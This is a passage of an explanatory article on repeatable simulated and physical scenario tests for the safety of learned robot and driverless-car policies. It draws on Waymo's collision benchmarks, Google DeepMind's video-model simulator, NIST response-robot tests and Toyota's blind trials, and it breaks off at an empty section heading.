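# Repeatable simulated scenarios as a safety test for learned robot behaviour

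## What a repeatable scenario test is

A repeatable scenario test checks how a robot behaves around people before it gets near any. Engineers describe a situation, build it in a computer simulation, connect the robot's control program to a simulated body, and count how often someone would have been harmed. Because the situation is simulated, they can run it again next week, a thousand times with small changes, or on a later version of the program. Developers use these tests for robot arms, mobile robots, drones and driverless vehicles. They have used them longest for driverless vehicles, and much of the vocabulary comes from that field.

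The program under test is a policy, a learned program that turns the robot's sensor readings into actions. Training adjusts the policy's numerical parameters, often millions of them, until its output matches recorded examples or earns a high enough score. Because the policy consists of these numbers rather than hand-written rules, a reviewer cannot point to a line that makes the robot brake for people.

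### Why learned behaviour has to run

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) assessed what share of the software methods in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, still applies to a model that nobody can interpret. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. By this measure, 97% of the testing methods still apply, but only about a quarter of the verification methods do, because inspections and walkthroughs need something readable.

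That score assumes a full specification. Without one, about half of the methods of both kinds no longer apply to a readable model, so testing suffers too. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, for example. A scenario test avoids part of this problem because "do not touch the worker" is easy to specify even when "recognise a worker" is not.

Retraining is a second reason to run the policy. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) took a driving planner (the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path) that passed 48 of 56 simulated scenarios and updated it on new driving records, one group of situations at a time. They trained only small add-on modules amounting to 0.61% of the planner's parameters. Afterwards the planner failed 28 scenarios that it had passed before, and passed 2 that it had failed. When they mixed stored examples from earlier groups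 into the training, the planner lost only 1 scenario and gained 2, so most of the damage was avoidable. They had to run both updated planners to find out which update had caused the damage.

Retraining can also make robot arms worse. In *F4R* (2026), an arm's success at putting a cup on a coaster fell from 60% to 50% after one round of targeted retraining, and reached 90% only after a second. If a policy fails on a single unfamiliar container, its developers have to recheck everything else it could do after the repair, which *Teach and Grow* (2026) calls the "retraining tax". They have to recheck case by case, because totals can hide failures in individual cases. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), on models that predict how a scene will develop, describes a repair that moved overall accuracy from 48.3% to 48.5%, so a check on the total would have passed both the faulty and the repaired version.

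### One test, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a warehouse robot carries bins along the aisles and has learned to stop or go round when a worker steps into its aisle. Its developers keep a suite of 60 scenarios and run each with 50 seeds, for 3,000 runs in all.

A scenario describes a situation that unfolds over time, including its place, objects, people and their movements. In one of the 60, a worker comes out from behind a rack while the loaded robot approaches, pauses in mid-aisle, and walks on. The description gives ranges for the worker's pace, the length of the pause and the time at which the worker steps out. A description with ranges like these is a logical scenario in the international standard's terms, which FAME's *Logical scenario* (2025) records in an online taxonomy. When every parameter has an explicit value, it becomes a concrete scenario, according to FAME's *Concrete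 scenario* (2025). The scenario can then be run, and a plainer name for it is a test case. For driverless vehicles, BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* also calls for an identifier, an objective, the steps, the test platform and the expected result.

The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run. In the warehouse suite, it sets the worker's pace and timing within the ranges, and the noise on the robot's sensors, so each pairing of scenario and seed is one test case. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of household tasks for a robot arm, instead fixes 1,000 scenes completely and runs each with three seeds that vary only the policy's own random sampling. This also gives 3,000 runs per policy, but they cover only 1,000 distinct scenes.

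Then the run starts. A run is one execution of a test case from start to end. The policy receives simulated sensor readings and returns an action. The simulator moves the robot accordingly, moves the worker, computes the new sensor readings, and passes them back to the policy. Engineers call this cycle the closed loop, and it repeats many times in each simulated second. At regular intervals, the simulator also logs at least the position of everyone and everything that moves.

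The last part of the test is the pass or fail rule. In the warehouse example, where both the robot and the numbers are invented, a run fails if the robot touches the worker or comes within half a metre of the worker while moving faster than 0.3 metres per second. A program applies the rule to every step of the log, so a near miss in the middle of the run counts even if the run ends safely.

However, a policy can pass a run that never tested it. Suppose a new version of the policy slows down at every rack corner. The worker, scripted to step out at the fourth second, now crosses before the robot arrives, and the run counts as a pass. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes scoring whether the intended encounter took place before scoring the policy's response to it, and retiming or rerouting the other road users during the run so that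 the encounter does take place. With these adjustments, two policies no longer meet exactly the same traffic.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, carried out the whole procedure on Apollo, an open-source driving program. Their scenario was a right turn at a junction, with a pedestrian who starts to cross, hesitates and goes on. They let three parameters vary within set ranges (when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate) and drew 1,294 test cases from those ranges. The rule was that the car must always stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian, and about 2% of the test cases broke it. In one, the pedestrian set off after 10.54 seconds, walked 4.50 metres and hesitated for 2.67 seconds, and the car came within 2.23 metres. The pattern of failures was not simple, and Fremont and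 colleagues concluded that a few hand-picked cases would not have uncovered it.

### Why a recording cannot replace the loop

Open-loop testing, a cheaper alternative, feeds the policy recorded video from real aisles and compares its output with what a good driver did. Its weakness, as *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) explains, is that the policy's actions don't affect what it sees next. If the policy brakes half a second late, the next frame of the video still comes from a vehicle that braked on time. Small deviations that do no harm in a four-second clip can grow into failures over a route of several minutes, which *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) calls the snowball effect. Open-loop testing also doesn't measure how well the policy recovers from mistakes, since the recording contains none.

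Tests on recordings and closed-loop tests can contradict each other. Li and colleagues compared twelve updates of a second planner with the version already in service. Six of the updates matched human drivers' paths more closely than the old version on recordings, but all twelve scored lower in closed loop. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* also gives a correlation of 0.90 between one safety-aware open-loop score and closed-loop driving. That is high enough for a quick first screening of candidates, but a release decision depends on comparing one update with its predecessor, and an open-loop score can rank those two in the wrong order.

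*DriveE2E* (2025) combines simulation with replay by generating new sensor views for the car under test while moving all other traffic along recorded tracks. This keeps the traffic realistic and the test easy to repeat, but no other road user reacts to the car. In the warehouse, a recorded worker would walk straight into a robot that had stopped where the robot in the recording had not.

### Two uses of repetition

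Exact replay means running a test case again with the same seed and settings to get the same result, which helps engineers find faults. Suppose one of the 3,000 warehouse runs ends with the robot's corner against the worker's shin. An engineer replays it, stops it just before the contact, and checks whether the sensors missed the worker or the policy misjudged the worker's pace. After the repair, the engineer runs the same test case on the new policy. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that this kind of debugging relies on the failed test producing the same trace each time. That requires a deterministic simulator, one that always gives the same output for the same starting state, inputs and seed, and many simulators don't meet this requirement. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*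 (2026) recommends recording the full state at every physics step, which lets engineers examine the original run even when a rerun goes differently.

Varied repetition means running a scenario many times with different seeds or parameters to estimate the robot's failure rate, which is the share of runs, under a stated mix of scenarios, that end in a safety failure. If 12 of the 3,000 warehouse runs fail, the estimated failure rate is 0.4%, with a margin of error that depends on the number of runs. Exact replay can't be used to estimate this rate, because every rerun gives the same result.

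The stated mix matters as much as the count. Fremont and colleagues' 2% is a share of test cases drawn evenly from chosen ranges, at one junction, with a pedestrian who always hesitates, so it doesn't estimate how often Apollo endangers people in a city. The warehouse's 0.4% would also change if the developers swapped ten easy scenarios for ten hard ones, even though the robot would be just as safe.

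A set of test cases becomes a benchmark when the cases and the scoring stay fixed, so that different teams can compare results. Bench2Drive, a widely used driving benchmark, has 220 routes, each built around one awkward situation, with set scores for driving quality, success, efficiency and comfort. Results are comparable only under the same protocol. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that strong scores on three well-known driving benchmarks support three different claims. Even within one protocol, small differences may mean nothing, because the same model's driving score on Bench2Drive varies by about 5 points between random seeds.

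### What counts as a safety failure

A safety failure is a run that breaks a stated safety limit. The simplest limit is on contact, which occurs when the robot or its load touches a person. A limit can also be set on separation distance, the gap between robot and person, usually taken at its smallest in the run. Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, so a robot three metres from a worker and closing at 1.5 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. A limit on contact force can allow a light brush but not a blow.

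These quantities don't always agree, as in the track tests that Fremont and colleagues ran after their simulations. In the one run where the car hit the pedestrian dummy, the smallest time to collision was 2.10 seconds, longer than in six runs without a collision. The car had been inching forward, and a slow approach gives a long time to collision right up to the impact. The smallest distance in that run was 2.06 metres, because they measured from the centre of the car, 2.1 metres behind its front bumper. A limit on either number therefore means little unless the test also states how the number is measured.

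Checking for breaches of a stated rule can catch problems that a single distance or force measurement cannot, especially events that happen in the wrong order. Peng and colleagues require the arm to close a jar before lifting it. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) has rules against reaching into a half-open drawer and against touching clean items after raw food. Both teams write such rules in a formal logic with operators for "always" and "until". A program translates each rule into a small automaton, which follows the run step by step and records when the rule is broken.

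Safety is measured separately from task success, which is what robotics usually reports. Peng and colleagues found that between 6% and 21% of their trained policies' successful runs broke a safety rule on the way. Policies with no training on these tasks broke no rule in 78% to 83% of runs, but they completed almost none of the tasks, and in at least half of those clean runs the arm never touched a relevant object. In the runs where it did, it broke a rule 30% to 54% of the time. After training, one policy, SmolVLA, acted far more often, so its overall violation rate rose from 16.8% to 37.3%, even though its rate fell among runs in which it touched something. A warehouse robot that stands still all day has a failure rate of zero, so its developers need to count deliveries as well as failures.

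### Outside the simulator

A simulated scenario test has three physical counterparts. In a laboratory trial, engineers stage the scenario with the real robot in a controlled room. On a test track, they run the real vehicle among dummies and inflatable cars whose movements they control. In supervised field use, the robot does its job among real people while someone stands ready to stop it.

People disagree about how much weight simulated runs should carry relative to other evidence. Some think simulation should do most of the safety testing, since developers can stage thousands of dangerous encounters there without endangering anyone. Others would judge safety on physical robots because of the reality gap, the difference between what happens in the simulator and in the world. A third group thinks developers should have to produce simulated, track and field evidence together, as a proposed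 UN regulation on automated driving would require, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

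## The case for doing most safety testing in simulation

Some safety tests would hurt someone if the robot failed. For example, a physical test of whether an arm will close its gripper on a person's fingers requires someone to put their fingers in the way. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) that "when the objective is to evaluate safety, hardware evaluation is often simply infeasible." Their robots follow instructions in everyday language and handle everyday objects, so the possible hazards include plastic on a stove and broken glass on the floor. Staging enough of these scenes to test a policy properly would endanger a laboratory's staff and equipment.

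Other dangers are too rare to wait for. Before the driverless taxi company Waymo started its service in San Francisco, its engineers searched their recorded driving for the kind of sudden conflict they wanted to test. They found so few that they looked instead for conditions that could lead to one, such as dense crowds (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022, *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*). They then staged the conflicts for use in the simulator. In one, a pedestrian breaks out of a crowd into the car's path, and in another, someone jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

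Simulation also makes comparisons fairer. When engineers test two versions of a policy on a real arm, the objects have shifted slightly and the light has changed by the time the second version runs. In a simulator, both versions can start from exactly the same state. Running the same test case with both versions, called a paired test, makes it much easier to attribute a difference in results to the policy.

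Engineers can repeat the whole simulated suite whenever the software changes, to catch any damage from retraining. Kusano and colleagues wanted a full evaluation within several weeks of choosing a candidate release, and judged that a large programme of track tests would take too long.

### A video model as the simulator

A conventional simulator calculates physics from three-dimensional models of every object in the scene, which someone has to build. Soft objects and people are especially hard to simulate, and making the images look like real camera footage can take months. Choromanski and colleagues instead used Google's Veo 2, which generates video from text, and trained it further on recordings of robots at work. The resulting model takes the current camera images and the robot's next planned positions and generates the images that the cameras would record next. When connected to the policy,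 it runs a closed loop without a physics engine. It generates the views from the robot's four cameras together to keep them consistent.

To check the predictions, Choromanski and colleagues ran eight versions of a policy on a real two-armed robot, on five tabletop tasks such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They tested 80 combinations of scene and instruction, including some instructions with typing errors and some in another language. Each simulated run began from the first camera images of the matching real trial. The simulated success rates ranked the eight versions accurately and correlated with the real ones.

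The team then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, and built the same scenes on real tables. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would reduce performance least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object most. The videos also showed why the unfamiliar objects caused trouble. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a banana, a familiar object. Comparing policies on unfamiliar objects was harder because every policy did badly. The team ran more than 1,600 real trials, so collecting the evidence for this simulator took a lot of hardware work.

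### Looking for unsafe behaviour

The same editing method can add a hazard to a scene without anyone having to set it up. Choromanski and colleagues generated pairs of images and instructions, then filtered them with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that handles both text and images. The filter kept a pair only if the scene contained something hazardous, such as a knife or a full glass, and if judging the danger required both the image and the instruction. The scene also had to contain an ambiguity, such as two bottles, one of which is unsafe to pick up, or a person within the robot's reach. They left out instructions that are clearly dangerous without the image, such as pouring bleach over electronics, because a separate filter can reject those without running the policy.

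The team published two of the resulting failures in detail. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the policy moved the gripper to the block and touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid with a pair of scissors still inside, which could have broken the screen. They rebuilt both scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

That is good evidence that the method can find real faults before anyone gets hurt. It doesn't show how often the robot would cause harm, because the team gave examples but no failure rate. Measuring how many dangers the simulator misses would require rebuilding scenes it had predicted to be safe, but the team reports rebuilding only scenes in which it had predicted trouble.

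The team acknowledge other limits of the simulator. Each run lasts eight seconds, too short to show a hazard that builds up over a minute. The generated video is least reliable when the gripper touches things, especially small ones, and in one run an object appeared from nowhere while the robot was handling another. This is a problem for a safety test because contact is often what is being tested. People also had to watch and score the videos, so a suite of thousands of runs would still take a lot of labour until automatic scoring is good enough.

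Predicted success rates were also lower than the real ones. Underpredicting success can still hide unsafe behaviour, because a simulated arm that fumbles more than the real one may also fail to reach a hand that the real one would touch.

### Waymo's model driver

A count of simulated crashes is hard to interpret without a baseline, because even an excellent driver may be unable to avoid a car that runs a red light at high speed. Waymo therefore tests its driving software and a computer model of a careful human driver in the same simulated conflict and compares the outcomes.

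The conflicts come from police crash databases, crash investigations, videos of crashes and near-crashes in ordinary driving, and Waymo's own test vehicles. In each conflict, another road user makes a surprising move and the Waymo car has to respond. Engineers most often stage the conflict on a closed track, with trained drivers or mannequins, and record it with the car's sensors. They then rebuild it in simulation, where they can change the other road users' speeds or positions until the car has to brake or swerve urgently. If a conflict is too fast to stage safely, or needs something the track lacks, such as a tram, they generate the sensor data artificially.

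The model driver is called NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Its reaction time comes from data on human drivers, who respond sooner when a situation turns surprising quickly. The simulation tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best of the three outcomes. Real drivers have to choose one without knowing how it will end, and they all sometimes look away from the road, so the benchmark is stricter than a real driver in both respects. According to Kusano and colleagues, NIEON prevented 84% of the risk of serious injury in reconstructed fatal crashes when it was the driver responding to the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) uses the same model to assess Waymo's software in reconstructed fatal crashes.

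Waymo compares the software with the model driver on two measures, the number of collisions of any kind and the number with a substantial risk of serious injury. The threshold for that risk is lower for child pedestrians than for adults. To pass, the software has to do at least as well as the model driver in every group of similar conflicts, across all conflicts with vehicles, and across all those with pedestrians and cyclists. This grouping prevents good results with cars from offsetting bad ones with pedestrians.

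For the San Francisco and Phoenix services, the suite held more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and 48% of the scenarios involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Kusano and colleagues, who all worked at Waymo, report that the software passed but don't give the collision counts, so an outsider can't tell by how much it passed.

The suite isn't meant to estimate a crash rate either. Its scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur on the road, and the engineers avoided adding many that the model driver would always survive or could never survive, because those can't distinguish good driving from bad. The test also leaves out sensor failures and any later crash among other road users that the car's evasive move might cause. Waymo covers equipment failures with other methods.

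### Rerunning the suite after each change

Kusano and colleagues kept a finite set of scenarios partly to compare one release with the next. Automatically generating new scenarios to suit each release may reveal more unknown failures, but the releases are then no longer tested on the same scenarios. Engineers can also run the fixed suite on a single software change, long before there is a release candidate. When the cars also had to operate in light fog, engineers reran the whole evaluation with simulated fog.

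Such comparisons need a simulator that gives nearly the same results each time it tests the same software. The team ran the suite about ten times on unchanged software. In 95% of cases, a group's collision score moved by no more than 1.5% of the number of scenarios in the group. A bigger change is therefore probably due to a change in the software.

In one comparison, the new release had more simulated collisions than the old one in a group of scenarios where pedestrians cross in front of the car, though it still met the pass criterion. Engineers reviewed the runs and found that the old release had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. This also changed when the model driver began to react, and measured against that driver, the difference was one extra collision. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no further changes.

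The fixed suite alerted the engineers to the worse score, and they could examine every run before deciding. A sceptic could still object that the company explained the score away. The engineers also needed considerable judgement to interpret the simulator's counts.

Engineers add scenarios to the suite as road testing turns up new conflicts. When test drivers took over from the software, engineers simulated what would have happened if the software had stayed in control. They reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which the car was responding to someone else, found that the suite had no equivalent for 106 of them, and added scenarios to cover those cases. Nearly half of the missing cases involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways.

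### A fuller model of the human driver

Waymo now also has a more detailed model driver called ReD, short for Reference Driver. Waymo (2026) likens it to a crash-test dummy that stands in for a driver's behaviour instead of a passenger's body. NIEON mainly models when a person would react, while ReD also models what the person does next and how they change course as the situation develops. Researchers at Waymo and Delft University of Technology describe the science behind ReD in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Communications*. Their model is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience which holds that living things act to keep surprise low.

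The simulated driver estimates another vehicle's distance and speed from its apparent size and how quickly that size grows. It projects many possible paths for that vehicle, favouring those that follow the rules of the road. Surprise builds up as the driver's current plan looks worse, and when it reaches a set threshold, the driver makes a new plan. The driver evaluates only a limited number of options, as a person under pressure would, and weighs the risk of a crash against losing speed, leaving the lane and braking or steering harshly.

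In one run, the car in front starts to brake. The simulated driver takes 0.6 seconds to notice and another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold. Moving its foot to the brake takes 0.2 seconds more, so its own car begins to slow after 1.4 seconds.

Schumann and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand, using human data on two kinds of conflict, one in which a car in front brakes suddenly and one in which an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested the model without further tuning on a third kind, in which a car turns right at a junction without giving way. In two versions of this conflict, the model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. The model also crashed often in the version where most people crashed.

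That close match to human behaviour makes the model harder to use as a benchmark. In one version of the oncoming-car conflict, most of the human drivers crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. When the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans, the figure fell to 51.6%. A driverless car could match the original model in that scenario and still crash four times out of five. Whoever sets the benchmark therefore has to decide how much human limitation to build into it, which can't be determined from the data on human drivers.

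Schumann and colleagues compared their model with people, so their results don't show how Waymo's cars perform against it. They tested it with one other vehicle at a time, and that vehicle never reacted to the driver. The model also doesn't fully account for how people notice something moving across their view, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, so it would need more work before it could be used for the half of Waymo's suite that involves pedestrians or cyclists. Waymo says it uses ReD to assess its cars and that automation could allow tests on thousands of scenarios. It has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so outside researchers can examine the model.

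### Company claims about robots near people

Robot makers are now adopting this approach for robots that operate near workers. The chipmaker Nvidia is developing Halos, a safety framework for humanoid robots in warehouses, factories and eventually homes. Business Report, summarising a Bloomberg story in 2026, describes it as a standard way to test, validate and monitor robots before and during use, with simulation-based testing and fail-safes adapted from Nvidia's work on driverless cars. Simulation is only one part of Halos, which also relies on data from robots in service.

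Safeworld, a start-up founded in 2025, sells simulated safety tests to robot developers. It builds a digital copy of a particular site and runs thousands of encounters between the robot and realistic models of people, according to Cadena 3's *Safeworld busca convencer sobre la seguridad de los robots generativos de IA*. Its co-founder Kyle Wong gives the example of a blind corner in a factory, where the customer needs to know what speed or stopping distance will keep the robot from hitting someone. The warehouse robot has a similar problem at the end of a rack. The company also simulates robots tripping and falling, because these tests are difficult to repeat with a real machine. It promises to generate "rare but critical scenarios" and quantify risk, according to *SafeWorld*, a page on the site of its investor, a16z Speedrun.

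One of Safeworld's partners, Gritt Robotics, makes robots that help install solar panels. Its technology chief, Vishal Dugar, told Cadena 3 that safety has to be checked by experiment because formal proof is hard and people vary so much in how they look and behave. His argument supports running many varied tests, but it doesn't establish that Safeworld's simulated people behave enough like real ones. These are all the companies' own claims, and neither Nvidia nor Safeworld gives failure counts or a comparison with physical trials to support them in these accounts.

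### The hardware tests that remain

Leading users of simulation still do some physical tests, so the dispute is over how much to rely on simulation. Choromanski and colleagues recommend large-scale simulation together with "careful small-scale testing on hardware", although they warn that physical props can't reproduce every danger realistically. Riccardo Mariani, a vice president at Nvidia, distinguished the two roles more sharply in a talk that ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026, saying that simulation speeds up learning and deployment in the field proves the assumptions.

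Before each new driverless service, Waymo's engineers repeat about 70 of the simulated scenarios on a track with the same software, or roughly half a percent of the San Francisco and Phoenix suite. They check that the simulator produces at least as many collisions as the track does, and that in most runs the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one at each moment, which would mean that the simulator doesn't overstate the car's braking. The track runs use soft mannequins of pedestrians and cyclists, which the car can hit without injuring anyone, so the check doesn't cover the 52% of scenarios that involve other vehicles.

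## The case for judging safety on physical robots

People who would judge safety on physical robots argue from the fact that a simulator contains only what its builders put into it. If nobody modelled the film of dust on a warehouse floor, the simulated robot brakes on a clean floor in all 3,000 runs. A test on a real robot includes the dust without anyone having to model it, along with the wheel that has worn flat on one side, the smudge on the camera, the command that arrives a tenth of a second late, and the worker who hesitates because the robot did.

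A simulator's builders can add any of these details once they know it matters. They can model dust as lower friction and a late command as a delay. But nobody can list everything that a learned policy depends on, which may include the colour of the floor or the lag of one particular arm. More simulated runs won't reveal the effect of a missing detail, because every run leaves it out. They only give a more precise failure rate for the simulated conditions.

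Some evidence from companies that use simulation supports the objection. Google DeepMind's video simulator was least reliable when the gripper touched objects, and Waymo's suite leaves out sensor failures. Contact and sensor failures are both obvious ways a robot could hurt someone.

### Brooks's objection

The argument goes back at least to December 1991, when Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, spoke in Paris at the first European conference on artificial life. Researchers in that field borrowed ideas from biology, and some evolved robot programs instead of writing them. A computer generated many variants of a program, scored each one, kept the best, altered and recombined them, and repeated the process. This took many trials, so a simulator was the obvious place to run them. In *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, Brooks (1991) examined the difficulties of moving a program evolved in a simulator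 onto a physical robot.

Evolution makes the problem worse because selection keeps whatever scores well. If simulated wheels never slip, a variant that depends on perfect grip has an advantage, and after enough generations all the survivors may depend on it. Training a modern policy with reinforcement learning in a simulator carries the same risk.

Brooks proposed ways to make evolved programs work on mobile robots, but thought they would have to become ten to a hundred times more complex than any yet reported before they could compete with handwritten ones. He also explored how the structure of a robot's program relates to the shape of its body. This suggests that a test result applies to a policy on a particular robot, and may not hold for the same policy on a different body.

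*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to two other papers by Brooks, disputed his broader claim that AI research should be founded on mobile robots. It proposed working in real software environments such as operating systems and databases, where systematic experiments take less money, effort and expertise. That debate was about how to study intelligence, and software environments don't pose the physical dangers that robots do. But the point about money and effort also applies to safety testing. Researchers who evolved programs on real robots in the 1990s had to return the robot to its starting place before each trial, keep it powered, and repair it when constant battering broke it.

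### Making a physical trial repeatable

Engineers can make physical trials similar enough to compare, though no two are identical. For a robot arm, they can mark the table with tape to show where the cup and the coaster go. A more precise method is to overlay a saved photograph of the intended layout on the live camera picture and move each object until the two images match.

On a track, a low motorised platform can carry a soft dummy along a set line, starting when the vehicle reaches a set point. The dummy replaces a person, who couldn't step out at exactly the same instant twenty times and shouldn't be asked to step in front of a car.

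The test also needs tolerances, which are limits on how far a run may stray from the plan and still count. Suppose a car approaches at 40 kilometres per hour while a dummy crosses at 5. If the car travels 1 kilometre per hour too fast for four seconds, it gains 1.1 metres and reaches the crossing point a tenth of a second early. The dummy is then 14 centimetres short of its intended position, which could turn a graze into a miss. Crash-avoidance protocols for new cars, such as those of the European rating programme Euro NCAP, therefore limit errors in the speed and path of both the car and the dummy.

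Operators also introduce variation. Someone who hopes the new policy will win may unintentionally place the cup a little more conveniently for it. Blind trials guard against this because the operator doesn't know which policy is running. Motors also warm up and gripper pads wear down during the day, but these changes are unlikely to favour one policy consistently if a computer shuffles the trials.

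### Test courses for response robots

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leads the development of physical tests for response robots, the remotely operated machines that bomb technicians and emergency crews send into dangerous places. The standards body ASTM International publishes the tests. According to NIST's *Ground Robot Tests*, there are more than 50 test methods for ground, air and sea robots, and organisations have reproduced them at dozens of sites. Because every site builds the same course and follows the same script, buyers can compare results from different places and dates. Buyers have used the ground tests to specify more than $60 million worth of robots.

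One test measures sustained speed by having the robot straddle a 24-metre rope on the ground, drive along it, go round an obstacle and come back. NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2021) lists four faults: the rope becoming visible beside the robot, anyone touching the robot, anyone helping the operator, and a collision that forces the crew to reset or repair the course. The last rule keeps each repetition the same as the one before.

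A harder course consists of wooden ramps that slope at 15 degrees and form peaks and valleys. ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Mobility* (2020) allows the course to be built at several sizes, with a minimum clearance typically between 30 and 240 centimetres, but results from different sizes aren't comparable. A trial of 10 to 30 repetitions should take about a minute per repetition.

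The usual aim is to show 80% reliability with 80% confidence. NIST's form requires at least 10 repetitions with no faults, 20 with one fault, or 30 with three. A robot that succeeds exactly 80% of the time has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of completing ten repetitions in a row, so ten repetitions without a fault are decent evidence that the robot does better than 80%.

A failure rate of up to one in five may be acceptable for a bomb-disposal robot on a ramp with nobody nearby, but it would be far too high a limit on how often a robot hits a worker. Twenty physical trials can't show that the collision rate is anywhere near low enough. NIST lets test sponsors set stricter thresholds, but these require more repetitions.

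The ASTM ramp test also handles software changes in a way that doesn't suit learned policies. The robot's configuration has to stay the same throughout, and changing it during a trial invalidates the trial. But this rule mainly covers size, weight and major parts, and testers may typically disregard subtler software changes because they are hard to track. These changes matter most with a learned policy, as the failures of Li and colleagues' retrained driving planner showed.

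The tests also leave out the encounters that matter most for safety around people. An operator drives the robot from where they can't see or hear it directly, so the score partly reflects the operator's skill. NIST says its tests are "not intended to surprise anybody" and wants participants to practise them. As a sensible precaution, people on the ramp course have to stay outside or at a safe distance while the robot moves, and engage the emergency stop before they approach, so a robot could score perfectly without ever encountering a person.

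*Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement* (Norton, 2025) lists ASTM's response-robot methods for mobility, dexterity, sensors, endurance and mapping among the test methods applicable to humanoid robots. These methods could show whether a humanoid can cross rough ground without falling, which matters for the safety of anyone standing beside it. Testing whether it avoids people would require new courses with moving dummies. The existing methods are a good model for such tests because they use a course that anyone can build and a list of faults agreed in advance.

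### Toyota's blind trials

Toyota Research Institute ran many more trials to compare learned policies. Its team studied large behaviour models, which are policies trained on demonstrations of many tasks. They tested whether such a policy, after further training on one task, performs better than a policy trained on that task alone. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports 1,800 real trials, run blind and in random order, with carefully controlled starting conditions. Each policy had 50 attempts at each real task under each set of conditions, and generally 200 in simulation.

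On tasks included in the broad training, the further-trained models did better overall than the single-task policies, both in simulation and on real robots. The results for individual tasks were less clear. Under normal conditions, the difference was statistically significant in two of three real tasks and three of sixteen simulated ones. When the team changed the conditions from those in training, the difference was significant in two of five real tasks and ten of sixteen simulated ones. These last two results aren't directly comparable because the team made different changes in simulation than on real robots.

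The Toyota team treat the differences between policies as their main result and give less weight to the success rates. They could raise or lower a success rate by making the task easier or harder, for instance by spreading the objects over a wider area. They aimed for tasks that policies would complete about half the time, because differences are easiest to see at that rate. This is a good way to find out which policy is better, but a decision to let a robot work near people also depends on whether the better policy is good enough. A blind trial can't show whether it is unless the trial's conditions represent the robot's actual work.

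Simulation sometimes made the robots look worse than they were. On two tasks, every policy succeeded more often on the real robot than in the simulator, although the team had expected the reverse. When the task was to turn a mug the right way up, the simulator stopped each run at a time limit, while a human operator decided when to end a real trial. When the team applied the same limit to the real trials, the success rate fell to a similarly low level. When the task was to put a kiwi in the centre of the table, the robot behaved differently in the two settings for reasons the team hadn't yet explained. Without the physical trials, the team would have had no reason to suspect either problem.

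The study measured success and progress through each task, so its 1,800 trials do not provide a safety failure rate. The team also say that safety-critical behaviour in changing surroundings remains hard to assess. Researchers could run blind trials with a stated safety limit and a dummy hand on the table, and count contacts as well as successes.

### RoboArena's varied trials

Controlled trials at one laboratory may reveal little about how a robot would perform in another. In *RoboArena*, Atreya and colleagues (2025) gave up much of the control to get more variety. Evaluators at seven academic institutions chose their own tasks and surroundings. The only strict requirement was that each evaluator compare two policies without knowing which was which. The project then combined their preferences into a ranking of seven policies.

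Seven policies make 21 possible pairs, so the 612 comparisons average about 29 per pair. According to *RoboColosseum* (2026), which describes another large robot-testing project, RoboArena's rankings matched a reference ranking from exhaustive testing more closely than conventional single-site tests did. A policy that happens to suit one laboratory's table and lighting gets less of an advantage when the trials take place in seven institutions.

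The Bradley–Terry model, which Chatbot Arena uses to rank language models, is a standard way to combine such comparisons. It gives each competitor a positive strength, and estimates the probability that evaluators will prefer A to B as A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If A's strength is 3 and B's is 1, evaluators should prefer A in 75% of comparisons. The strengths that best fit all the results determine the ranking. *RoboColosseum* also includes a ranking from paired physical trials, and can direct expensive robot time towards pairs whose order is still uncertain.

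RoboArena's comparisons can't be repeated identically. If a policy does badly in one comparison, the cause could be the lighting, the object, the wording of the instruction or the position of the camera, and all of these may differ in the next one. *RoboColosseum* points out that this makes it hard to run a controlled experiment on any single factor. Developers who retrain a policy can't put it through the same 612 comparisons again to see what has changed. The variety is also limited, since every institution used the same type of robot arm.

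A ranking also gives only the order of the policies, not how often each one does something unsafe. The top-ranked policy could still touch a person's hand once in every fifty trials. Evaluators who choose their own tasks have good reason to avoid dangerous ones, so RoboArena's varied tasks probably cover ordinary kitchens and desks better than hazards.

### The cost of physical trials

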